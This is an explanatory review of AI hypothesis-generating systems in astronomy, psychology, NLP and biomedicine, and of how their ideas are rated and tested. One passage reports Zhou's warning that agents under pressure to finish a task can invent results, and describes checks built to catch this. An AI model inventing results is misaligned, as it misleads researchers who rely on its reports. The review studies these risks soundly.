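A dark halo would add gravity, so a cluster could keep stars that move too fast for its visible mass to hold. But GPT-4 did not say how fast these stars should move, or what measurement would count against a halo. A test would also have to account for the Milky Way's gravity, which disturbs stars at the edge of a cluster.

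The sample critique in the paper's appendix is of a different proposal, to measure the Milky Way's gravitational field from images, simulations and spiral patterns in the motions of stars. Its objections are that dust and crowding can distort brightness measurements, that the simulations might be too coarse, and that the proposal did not explain how it would correct for biases in the surveys. These objections are sensible, and Ciucă and colleagues say that such critiques can rival those of human experts. But the objections are all about methods, so the idea behind the project could still be wrong even if an astronomer answered every one.

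In another example, GPT-4, given 1,000 papers but no criticism, proposed looking for unknown stars and dwarf galaxies in uncharted parts of the Galactic plane, "particularly in the South Galactic cap". The critic was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The plane is the band of the Milky Way across the sky, and the cap is the region around the Galactic pole, far from the plane. The proposal is also a research idea, not a hypothesis.

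Three years later, researchers in this field still relied on ratings. *Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* (2026), in *EPJ Data Science*, presents AstroInsight, a system that drafts research ideas for large astronomical datasets and refines them repeatedly, with experts checking them. Human experts and a language model scored the drafts for novelty, and the averages were a little over 3 out of 6. The paper also reports that the ideas matched or exceeded human ones in originality and feasibility on several topics. Comparing them with human ideas is more useful than rating them on a scale that has an imagined PhD student as one of its points. But the abstract reports no test of an idea on astronomical data, and a score near the middle of the scale is not strong evidence of novelty.

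### Explaining the light of galaxies

Mephisto, a system built around GPT-4o, starts from measurements of individual galaxies, so its hypotheses are narrow, for example that a particular galaxy contains a lot of dust or a black hole that is pulling in gas. *Interpreting Multi-band Galaxy Observations with Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, and *Mephisto* (Sun, Ting and colleagues, 2025) tests it more fully.

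Mephisto's input is a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, and its brightness through a few dozen filters, each for a different band of wavelengths. GPT-4o also receives a simple model of the galaxy and a list of the bands in which the model is too bright or too faint. It suggests four changes to the model, such as more dust or a recent burst of star formation. An established program called CIGALE calculates the light each changed model would produce and compares it with the measurements. Mephisto continues from the promising models, forming a search tree of about 36 steps.

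The main measure of fit is

χ² = Σ [(Oᵢ − Pᵢ) / σᵢ]²

where Oᵢ is the observed brightness in band i, Pᵢ is the model's prediction, and σᵢ is the uncertainty of the measurement. A smaller χ² means a closer fit. Mephisto gives priority to the number of bands in which the prediction lies within the uncertainty, and uses χ² to choose between models that do about equally well on that count.

Sun and colleagues tested Mephisto on 256 varied galaxies and compared it with an exhaustive search through 360 million models. Mephisto calculated only about 1% as many models, but its χ² was generally within 20% of the exhaustive search's, and sometimes better. Its estimates of the galaxies' stellar masses typically agreed with the exhaustive search's to within a factor of two.

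CIGALE, not a panel of experts, scored these proposals by how well they fit the measurements. This is a stricter test than expert opinion because a model can fail it. But Mephisto used the same measurements to develop and test each model. Its models typically have 8 to 12 adjustable parameters, and a flexible model can fit well for the wrong reasons. The result is therefore not a data-supported hypothesis as this report uses the term. To get one, the team could withhold a few bands until the end and check whether the chosen model predicts them, or obtain a detailed spectrum of the galaxy.

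The hardest trial involved 31 Little Red Dots, compact red objects that the James Webb Space Telescope found in the early universe. Astronomers had two main explanations for them: intense star formation or a growing black hole, either one behind dust. Mephisto arrived at both explanations but could not settle which was right, because they fitted the sample as a whole about equally well.

Even that success is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues argue that GPT-4o could hardly have known about objects discovered after its training, but the 2025 paper cites work on them from 2023, so the model may have seen such work in training. CIGALE also included dust and a growing black hole as components, so a search that tries adding and removing the black hole will arrive at two scenarios.

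Agreement with published work is a weak check here. For an object called JADES 79803, the 2024 paper describes the version with a black hole as free of dust, while the 2025 paper gives that version more dust than the one without. Both papers report agreement with the same earlier study. One of the descriptions may be a mistake, but if so, comparison with that study didn't catch it.

Mephisto also struggled with a newer explanation, in which dense gas surrounds the black hole. Sun and colleagues blame this partly on CIGALE's limited set of components and partly on the language model's weakness at open-ended reasoning. They call the system a copilot for astronomers. According to the review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), researchers have since used Mephisto on Zangetsu, a faint, diffuse galaxy so unusual that conventional fitting was unreliable.

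### Meteorites, soil and the origin of life

*AstroAgents* (Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates hypotheses from mass spectrometry data, which identify the molecules in a sample. The data came from eight meteorites and ten soil samples. The system received a table of compounds and the samples that contained them, along with research papers chosen by the user. It had eight agents, each a language model with different instructions. One described patterns in the table, and a planner divided the compounds among three "scientists", which wrote hypotheses. The other three removed duplicates, searched the literature and criticised the hypotheses.

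The critic was told to reward novelty and penalize vagueness, and its comments went back to the data analyst for another round. The team ran ten rounds, according to the *Nature* news story *AI scientist 'team' joins the search for extraterrestrial life* (2025).

Some of the hypotheses were about molecules that could be reliable signs of life, and others were about chemical reactions common to different meteorites, according to MOW's *L'intelligenza artificiale scoprirà la vita extraterrestre*, an Italian magazine article. As an invented example, suppose a compound appeared in the soil samples but in none of the meteorites, and the system proposed it as a sign of life. Finding the compound in another meteorite would count against the proposal, unless it had got in after the meteorite landed. The original 18 samples couldn't confirm the proposal, because the system had used them to form it.

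MOW reports that Denise Buckner, an astrobiologist at NASA and an author of the paper, assessed every hypothesis herself. The team ran the system once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced 101 hypotheses, and once with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which produced 48. Buckner judged 36 of Gemini's hypotheses plausible and 24 of those novel, so about one in four was both plausible and new to her. The paper's headline figures, 36% plausible and 66% of those novel, match these counts, so they seem to describe Gemini's hypotheses alone.

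In their talk slides, *Agentic AI at the Dawn of Life*, Stockton, Saeedi and Aghazadeh (2025) report that Gemini's hypotheses scored higher for novelty but contained more logical errors, while Claude's were clearer and more consistent with the literature. The ratings came from one person, so they can't establish a general rule, but they fit the point by Smalheiser and colleagues that more surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true. The slides list laboratory tests of the hypotheses as future work, so as of October 2025 the team appears not to have checked any of them against new samples.

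### Testing hypotheses on public archives

Astronomers can often test a hypothesis without collecting new data, whereas laboratory biologists usually have to run a new experiment. This is because of what Ciucă and colleagues call astronomy's "open sky" policy, under which observatories release most datasets immediately or after a short period of exclusive use, and anyone can download them. Testing a claim about stars that Gaia has already measured takes computing and an astronomer's time, but no telescope time.

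To test the dark matter proposal, an astronomer could choose a set of globular clusters and calculate how fast the stars at their edges should move with and without a halo. Before looking at the data, she would write down which result would count against the halo. This would still not be an experiment, because astronomers cannot control how much dark matter a cluster contains. But it could produce a data-supported hypothesis, which a later survey could check again.

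When tests take little effort, researchers can try so many hypotheses that some false ones pass by luck. The model may also have seen the results in training, because astronomers have already published a great deal about the best-known surveys. Testing on observations released after the model's training reduces this second risk.

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) warns that agents under pressure to finish a task can invent results. Zhou's system downloads raw data from NASA's public archive of X-ray and other high-energy observations and writes its own analysis tools. Before a new tool enters the toolkit, the system runs it repeatedly, scans it for phrases that tend to accompany invented values, and has a model from another company review the code. A person then decides whether to promote the tool to the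 trusted set. Zhou used the system to compare X-ray polarisation with another property of the radiation across 29 observations, which shows that agents can do this kind of archival work. The abstract does not present the analysis as a test of a hypothesis the agents had proposed.

Hogg (2026), in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, objects to such systems altogether, arguing that they remove human interpretation from science and will make astronomers distrust the literature. Checks like Zhou's address invented numbers but not Hogg's objection about interpretation.

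A test on real data can still mislead if its benchmark is wrong, as a comparison in *ASTRA* (White, 2026) shows. White deliberately gave ASTRA, a system that combines statistical algorithms with checks against physics, twice the correct value for a benchmark used to decide whether filaments of gas in space are in balance. The error was large enough to reverse the conclusion. ASTRA derived the benchmark from the underlying equations and corrected it, but language-model agents given a wrong benchmark for the same task accepted it in all six runs.

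ASTRA also looked for cause and effect in Gaia's data on stars, but the links in the resulting graph had no direction. In a search of 4,999 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, it flagged 197 as unusual, and White could classify the most extreme ones from spectra that the program had not seen. The spectra provided a check on the program's ability to find unusual galaxies, but did not test a hypothesis about why they are unusual. White claims no discovery. For that, he would require predictions about relationships the operators don't already know, registered before anyone sees the relevant data, with follow-up observations specified in advance.

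None of the studies described here reports that a language model's hypothesis passed or failed a test of that kind. *AstroGenesis* (2026) describes a system that combines literature with measurements of astronomical sources, and presents the system's hypotheses as suggestions for researchers to validate. *StarWhisper Telescope* proposes a larger role for AstroInsight, which would supply ideas and choose ways to test them. Other software would send feasible observing plans to telescopes, and the results would return to the system.

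## Do novelty ratings predict what survives testing?

Most of the evidence for the psychology and astronomy systems consists of expert ratings. These would be much stronger evidence if highly rated hypotheses also tended to survive testing. To find out, researchers have to rate and test the same hypotheses and compare the results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this for 43 projects, though in language model research rather than natural science. They found almost no relationship between how novel an idea seemed before and after somebody carried it out.

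### Social psychologists rate GPT-3 and GPT-4

Banker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-Assisted Social Psychology Hypothesis Generation*, compared hypotheses from two language models with hypotheses from published research. For the first study, they trained a version of GPT-3 on more than 100,000 social psychology abstracts and had it complete sentences beginning "hypothesize that". The human hypotheses were sentences with the same opening that software collected from abstracts. Forty-seven social psychologists each rated 15 GPT-3 hypotheses and 15 human ones on a five-point scale, without knowing the source.

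The two sets scored about the same for clarity and impact, and the human hypotheses scored slightly higher for originality (2.82 against 2.72). Unlike Tong and colleagues, Banker and colleagues tested for equivalence, and concluded that any differences were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. But they treated the 1,410 ratings as independent although they came from only 47 people, so the conclusion is less certain than it looks.

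The second study used GPT-4 without extra training and prompted it to write "counterintuitive yet plausible" hypotheses that combined different subfields, were precise and included a comparison group. Another 56 psychologists rated GPT-4's hypotheses higher than the human ones on all five measures, by 1.27 points for clarity, 0.72 for relevance, 0.48 for impact, 0.31 for plausibility and only 0.19 for originality.

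The comparison favoured GPT-4 because it wrote each hypothesis to stand alone, whereas the human hypotheses were sentences taken from abstracts that might have explained their terms. A reader who can't tell what a sentence means is also unlikely to find it relevant or plausible.

Banker and colleagues did not test any of the hypotheses. In a published comment, *A Workflow for Human-Centered Machine-Assisted Hypothesis Generation*, Hermida Carrillo, Stachl and Talaifar (2024) questioned the request for counterintuitive ideas, because some psychologists blame the pursuit of surprising findings for their field's low replication rates.

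Arithmetic shows why it might have that effect. Suppose an experiment supports 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If 50 of 100 hypotheses are true, about 40 true ones and 2.5 false ones will pass, so 94% of those that pass are true. If the hypotheses are more surprising and only 10 are true, about 8 true ones and 4.5 false ones will pass, and the share falls to 64%.

Hermida Carrillo and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 can present invented information convincingly, and that people pay less attention when they work with a capable system. They propose that researchers tell the model about their interests, resources and current debates, check its suggestions against scientific databases, and refine the request. This should catch some old ideas, but the comment contains no evidence that it makes the hypotheses more likely to be true.

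### The same ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a more careful comparison in natural language processing. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding or factual accuracy. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Si picked the best of the system's ideas by hand to form a third group.

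A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide where they came from, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews. Novelty scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the system's top-ranked ideas and 5.81 for the system's ideas that the author had picked. The difference from the human ideas remained significant when the team averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

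The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of theirs during the study, and on average they placed them in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also had little agreement with one another. When the team used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated with novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

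In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas. They chose topics and then received an idea at random. Of the 43, 19 got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They worked for an average of 103 hours and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

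| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures, and the ranking reversed on each. The average AI idea ended up with an effectiveness score about halfway between 3 and 5. On the review form, 3 meant that the method was mostly no better than existing ones, and 5 meant mixed results.

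The evidence that the human ideas were better is weak, so it is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their early advantage. With one average score per project, the human lead after the projects were completed was not significant on any measure. It became significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

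The study also compared individual ideas' scores before and after the work. For novelty, the correlation was −0.02 among the AI ideas and −0.08 among the human ones, so ideas that seemed new on paper were no more likely than others to seem new later. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects. The 95% confidence interval for novelty among the AI ideas runs from about −0.4 to 0.4. Disagreement between reviewers would also make any real relationship look weaker. The published correlations compare each measure only with itself, so they don't show directly whether ideas that first seemed novel later proved effective.

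Chance may explain part of the fall in effectiveness scores. The AI ideas that researchers carried out started at 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, while the human ideas they carried out started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. Scores that are high or low by chance tend to move toward the average when other people rate the same ideas. This can't explain the fall in novelty scores, because the ideas carried out started with novelty scores close to the averages for the full sets.

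A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out, and many assumed success. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication "if the experiments show significant improvements". Later reviewers could see whether the method worked, and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poorly chosen metrics.

Some AI ideas also included overly ambitious plans. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, which reviewers found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same kind of substitution in six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the main result.

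### From prompting methods to natural science

Scores probably wouldn't fall by the same amounts in natural science. A project on prompting succeeds if the new method beats existing ones on some set of problems, and researchers can adjust the experiments as they go. A hypothesis such as the choir claim is about how the world works, and an excellent experiment may show that it is false. The final scores in the follow-up were still reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers had results to base them on. Si and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold outside AI research. Both studies used a model from 2024, and current models may propose better experiments.

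The reason for the fall is more likely to apply here. A psychologist who reads the choir hypothesis also has to guess the result of a trial, and can find the idea exciting partly because they assume it works. Natural scientists may be even worse at such guesses when a system is poorly understood.

To find out whether novelty ratings predict test results in psychology or biology, researchers would have to test a random sample of rated hypotheses, including those with low ratings. If they test only the highest-rated ones, they can't tell whether the others would have done just as well. The sample would also have to be fairly large. Si and colleagues point out that earlier studies had carried out only one or two AI-generated ideas each, too few for any statistical conclusion.

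### Proposals that already existed

Experts can also misjudge novelty itself. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 natural language processing specialists to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 proposals newly generated with the 2024 study's code, four examples published in that study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

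The specialists scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed the scores for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including documents for which the authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

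One of the confirmed cases was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example proposal from the 2024 study for estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. It matched a 2023 paper almost step by step. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appeared in the proposal as a "resonance graph". According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match.

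The audit did not include human proposals for comparison. Researchers also reinvent old methods, so specialists told to look for copying might have found it in some of the 49 human proposals. The instructions may also have encouraged high scores, since in four cases researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered a score by two points or more. The 24% is therefore good evidence that many AI proposals were not new, but it doesn't show that AI proposals are copied more often than human ones. Si answered Gupta and Pruthi's questions about the code, but the follow-up study, which came out four months after the audit, does not cite the audit.

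A reworded copy of a method that worked will probably work too, so a high success rate in tests could partly reflect copying. It is therefore important to check the literature before treating a successful test as a discovery.

Software is a poor substitute for such a check. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and then tried to detect them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the copying 88.8% of the time when given both documents, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to find the original through a literature search, which suggests finding the source is the harder part. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, missed all 36 disguised papers they submitted.

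Banker and colleagues relied on Turnitin to check that their GPT-3 hypotheses were new. Turnitin gave the human hypotheses, which were already in print, a plagiarism score of 94%, and GPT-3's 1%. The low score shows that GPT-3 had not copied sentences word for word, but it might still have reworded old hypotheses.

### Scientists judge hypotheses about their own research

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest rating study so far. It started with 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each preprint's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses, and another program discarded background that revealed the hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

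Each author received five of these hypotheses about their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue them. After excluding careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. They knew the subject unusually well because they had recently studied the same puzzle. But they knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they rated no human-written ones for comparison. Nobody tested the hypotheses afterwards.

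The scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as less novel and more probable. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match, was associated with a fall of about 0.3 points in novelty and a rise of about 0.3 in probability. This fits the view of Smalheiser and colleagues that surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true, although the scientists may also have favoured ideas like their own.

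Scientists gave probability the most weight when deciding what to pursue. One extra point for probability raised their willingness to pursue a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The reviewers of prompting ideas had mostly rewarded novelty and excitement, but they weren't choosing projects for themselves.

Every model in the study proposed less often than human authors that an expected effect is absent, for example that joining a choir makes no difference to sleep. Authors proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those cases none of the models did. A set of AI hypotheses is therefore likely to leave out some claims that would survive testing.

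Bao and colleagues also asked three language models to rate the hypotheses on the scientists' scales. The models rarely gave low scores, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any measure. They also favoured AI-written ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. The scientists' ratings can't show which hypotheses were really more novel, but a score like Gemini's clearly can't replace them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reviews written by language models focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

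### Measuring novelty automatically

Researchers also use formulas to score novelty, usually by measuring how far a hypothesis departs from existing text. One is embedding distance. Embeddings are vectors of the kind that Ciucă and colleagues used to find passages on similar subjects. If g is the hypothesis and c is the background, with vectors e_g and e_c, then

distance = 1 − cos(e_g, e_c)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a larger distance counts as more novel.

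Another measure is perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds the wording. The model reads the background and assigns a probability to each word of the hypothesis, given the words before it. For a hypothesis of n words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | c, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. (In practice, the calculation uses tokens instead of words.)

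Suppose the background describes poor sleepers who wake less often after joining a choir. The table gives invented scores for three explanations.

| Hypothesis | Word probabilities | Perplexity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular bedtimes reduce waking | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Regular bedtimes reduce gravity | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.00001 | 59 | 0.4 |
| Magnetic bedtimes reduce waking | 0.00001, 0.001, 0.2, 0.5 | 178 | 0.3 |

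The second and third hypotheses score as more novel than the first on both measures, although the second is false and the third is meaningless. Neither formula tests whether a claim is true or makes sense. Unusual wording can also raise the scores, so calling a matrix a "resonance graph" might make an old method look new. The measures can also understate novelty. "Regular bedtimes do not reduce waking" contradicts the first hypothesis but shares most of its words, so its embedding would probably be very close.

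Bao and colleagues tested these and several other measures on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses. The same scientist had rated both hypotheses in a pair, and the team checked how often each measure picked the one that scientist had found more novel. All the standard measures did about as well as chance. Language models did somewhat better when asked directly which of two hypotheses was more novel, agreeing with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

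The team then trained a language model on the scientists' preferences. On new pairs, it picked the hypothesis that scientists had judged more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better about 61% of the time. The model could help researchers sort a long list of hypotheses by how novel scientists are likely to find them. But it learned from opinions rather than experimental results, so there is no reason to expect it to predict test results better than the scientists do.

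## Biomedicine: recovering findings withheld from the model

Scientists who rate a hypothesis have to guess whether it is true, but a later study sometimes shows whether it is. In time-split evaluation, researchers give a model only information from before a cut-off date, then compare its hypotheses with findings published afterwards. Matches are evidence of skill only if none of the later findings leaked to the model and it produces more matches than a baseline, such as random guesses or people working from the same material.

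A hypothesis without a match may still be true. Suppose a system proposes 100 hypotheses, 40 of them true, and researchers study only 10 of those 40 in the following year. Even if all 10 studies succeed, the system recovers only 10 findings, and the other 30 true hypotheses look the same as the 60 false ones. Unusual hypotheses are the most likely to be missed this way, because scientists are less likely to be working on them already. A system that proposes popular ideas can therefore outscore one that proposes better but more unusual ideas.

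### Backgrounds and hypotheses from 2023

Qi, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (2023) and extended it in *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (2024). They used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to summarise biomedical papers as pairs of background knowledge and a corresponding hypothesis. They took 2,700 pairs, mostly for training, from papers dated before January 2023, and another 200 for testing from papers dated August 2023.

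The models received a background passage and had to write the hypothesis. They included GPT-3.5, several general-purpose open models, and two trained on medical text. All had training data from before March 2023. Some prompts also contained five example pairs, chosen at random or for their similarity to the question.

Qi and colleagues compared the output with the real hypotheses using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. ChatGPT also scored the output from 0 to 3 for four qualities:

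- novelty: whether it offers new information or perspectives
- relevance: how closely it relates to the topic
- significance: how much it would help in understanding or solving the problem
- verifiability: whether existing methods or data could test it

These are some of the results on the August 2023 papers.

| Model | BLEU | Novelty | Verifiability | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 15.52 | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
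| GPT-3.5, similar examples | 17.71 | 1.02 | 2.36 | 1.96 |
| WizardLM-13B, no examples | 12.03 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| WizardLM-13B, trained on the pairs | 19.73 | 0.97 | 2.26 | 1.79 |
| Llama-2-70B, random examples | 7.63 | 1.95 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B (medical), no examples | 22.37 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 1.41 |

Extra knowledge did not always help. Similar examples and further training made the hypotheses more verifiable but less novel. Letting a model search PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, made little difference, but dividing the work among several agents raised the scores. Qi and colleagues suggest that extra knowledge narrows the range of hypotheses a model considers.

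In this table, the model with the highest BLEU score has the lowest average rating, and the model with the lowest BLEU score has the highest rating. Neither measure counts recovered findings. BLEU rewards shared wording, so a hypothesis that states the opposite of the real one can score well and a correct paraphrase can score badly. The 2024 abstract states that the models generated "novel and validated hypotheses", but the evidence for "validated" is overlap in wording and individual examples that resemble published findings.

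Three biomedical experts also scored 100 test items for selected models, and their scores correlated above 0.7 with the automatic ones. Bao and colleagues later found much weaker agreement between language models and scientists judging hypotheses about their own research.

### BioDisco's agents

Ke, George and colleagues (2025) added a knowledge graph and repeated revision in BioDisco, a group of language-model agents. In the paper's worked example, a user asks about the role of GPR153, a receptor protein, in blood vessel injury.

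The Background agent searches PubMed and writes a summary. The Explorer looks up the topic in PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph from 2022, and retrieves connected genes, drugs and diseases. The Scientist uses the summary and the retrieved data to form three hypotheses. One was that GPR153 increases inflammation in the muscle cells of vessel walls through the YAP/TAZ signalling pathway, and that this makes the wall thicken after an injury.

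The Critic then scores each hypothesis out of 5 on each of Qi and colleagues' four qualities. The Reviewer looks for weaknesses and decides whether to search the graph or the literature again, and the Refiner rewrites the hypothesis. This cycle runs up to three times, but stops early if the score is high enough. In the example, the Refiner added another protein, CEBPB, as the step between GPR153 and the pathway.

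The Critic gave the first version 4 out of 5 for novelty because it linked GPR153 to YAP/TAZ, although the Background agent's summary had already listed YAP/TAZ among the pathways GPR153 affects. The literature search also found a 2025 paper reporting that GPR153 promotes inflammation in the same cells and contributes to changes in the vessel wall. Most of the hypothesis was therefore already in BioDisco's sources.

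### Testing BioDisco on later papers

For the first test, Ke and colleagues took 134 of Qi and colleagues' 200 pairs from August 2023. They used a version of GPT-3.5 with training data up to September 2021 and blocked PubMed articles published after December 2022. Another program turned the hypotheses into vectors to measure their similarity. BioDisco's hypotheses had a median similarity of 0.68 to the real ones, compared with 0.34 between real hypotheses on different topics.

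This comparison is too easy because two sentences about the same disease, even if one is false, will usually be more similar than sentences about different diseases. A better comparison would use false hypotheses on the same topic, or hypotheses that GPT-3.5 wrote without the other agents.

The second test used 300 pairs from TruthHypo, a set of relationships between genes, chemicals and diseases. BioDisco wrote a hypothesis about each pair, and another agent classified the relationship in it as positive or negative. The classification was correct for 90% of chemical–gene pairs, 82% of disease–gene pairs and 83% of gene–gene pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so this is a better result than the similarity scores. But Ke and colleagues had removed all pairs with no relationship, so the test didn't measure whether BioDisco can identify which pairs are related, which a scientist looking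 for new links would also need to do.

The dates are less clear in this test. Ke and colleagues say the relationships came from papers published "after 2024", and they let BioDisco search PubMed up to December 2024. If "after 2024" includes papers from 2024 itself, BioDisco could have found the relationships in its search.

They also removed parts of BioDisco to see what each contributed. Five versions, from GPT-4.1 alone to the full system, each wrote hypotheses on 100 topics. A language model compared the hypotheses in pairs and chose the better one for each of the four qualities. Ke and colleagues turned the choices into a score β for each version with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches:

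log(odds that i beats j) = α + βᵢ − βⱼ

Here α is any advantage a version gets from being shown first. If α is zero, a version that scores 1 higher than another should win about 73% of their comparisons.

The full system ranked first for novelty and significance, and GPT-4.1 alone ranked last. Adding the graph and literature search helped more than adding revision. No version was clearly best for relevance or verifiability. Nine human experts also found that revision made hypotheses more novel but not necessarily more verifiable.

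The removal experiment doesn't show which parts help BioDisco recover findings, because a language model judge chose the winners by preference. The Critic also steers each hypothesis towards the four qualities the judge rewards. Ke and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also object to time splits in general, because a hypothesis can be valuable even if a later study disproves it.

### Diabetes findings from 2024

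Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) did count matches in *BioVerge*. In their benchmark, a system receives two terms, such as "heavy metals" and "diabetic retinopathy", and must identify which of 12 relationships connects them. The system can search about 10.6 million relationships that software extracted from papers published before 2024. The test set has 177 relationships involving diabetes that first appeared in 2024.

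Yang and colleagues built an agent that proposes a relationship, evaluates its own proposal and revises it. The proposing and evaluating parts share a memory in one version and are separate in the other. All the methods used GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Relationships matched |
|---|---|
| Supplied with relevant articles, no agent | 43.37% |
| Agent with shared memory, best setting | 38.42% |
| No sources, no agent | 36.72% |
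| Supplied with extracted relationships, no agent | 32.20% |
| Agent with separate memories, best setting | 25.98% |

Simply supplying the model with articles scored highest, and the best agent barely beat a model with no sources. With only 177 questions, the differences between the top three could easily be due to chance. The agents' scores are also slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues tried four settings for each version and the table shows only the best result. Removing self-evaluation from the best agent lowered its score to 33.89%, or about eight fewer correct answers. A gap this small is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim that self-evaluation is a notable improvement.

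Random guessing can also be right more often than 12 possible relationships would suggest, because the benchmark's rules allow only three of them between a chemical and a disease: "associate", "cause" and "treat". Someone who knew the rules and picked one of the three at random would be right a third of the time.

The strict scoring may mark some good answers wrong, since a system that proposes a cause gets no credit if the software labelled the relationship an association. The novelty scores are far too generous, because any relationship missing from the earlier papers counts as new, and that includes most wrong answers. One agent scored 99.44% for novelty but matched only 17.51% of the relationships.

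*HypoKG* (2026) describes a much larger comparison, in which six models wrote a total of 13,200 hypotheses from paths in a biomedical knowledge graph. It examines how well the models base their hypotheses on the graph, not whether they predict later findings.

### How a virus without a tail spreads between species

The best-known recovered hypothesis concerns how pieces of DNA move between bacteria. Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, have a shell containing DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, spread by using parts of phages. One family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own shells but no tails. cf-PICIs are found in many bacterial species, even though a phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria.

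José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, worked out the answer with their teams before they put the question to an AI system. They describe the work in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*. For years they had assumed that infected bacteria release complete particles, with the tail attached. In one strain of *Klebsiella*, the islands copied themselves and filled their shells but never reached other bacteria, and the team attributed this failure to the recipient bacteria.

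The breakthrough came when a student deleted dormant phages from the DNA of *E. coli* one at a time and found that one deletion stopped the islands from spreading but not from copying themselves. This suggested that one phage activates an island and another provides its tail. The team then found that bacteria release shells without tails, which pick up loose tails from different phages outside the cell. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

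Costa had already tried Google's Co-Scientist, in which language-model agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses, on a problem about how bacteria pass DNA directly to one another, but testing its suggestions would have taken months. Penadés realised they could test the system immediately by asking it a question whose answer they knew but had kept secret while they applied for a patent.

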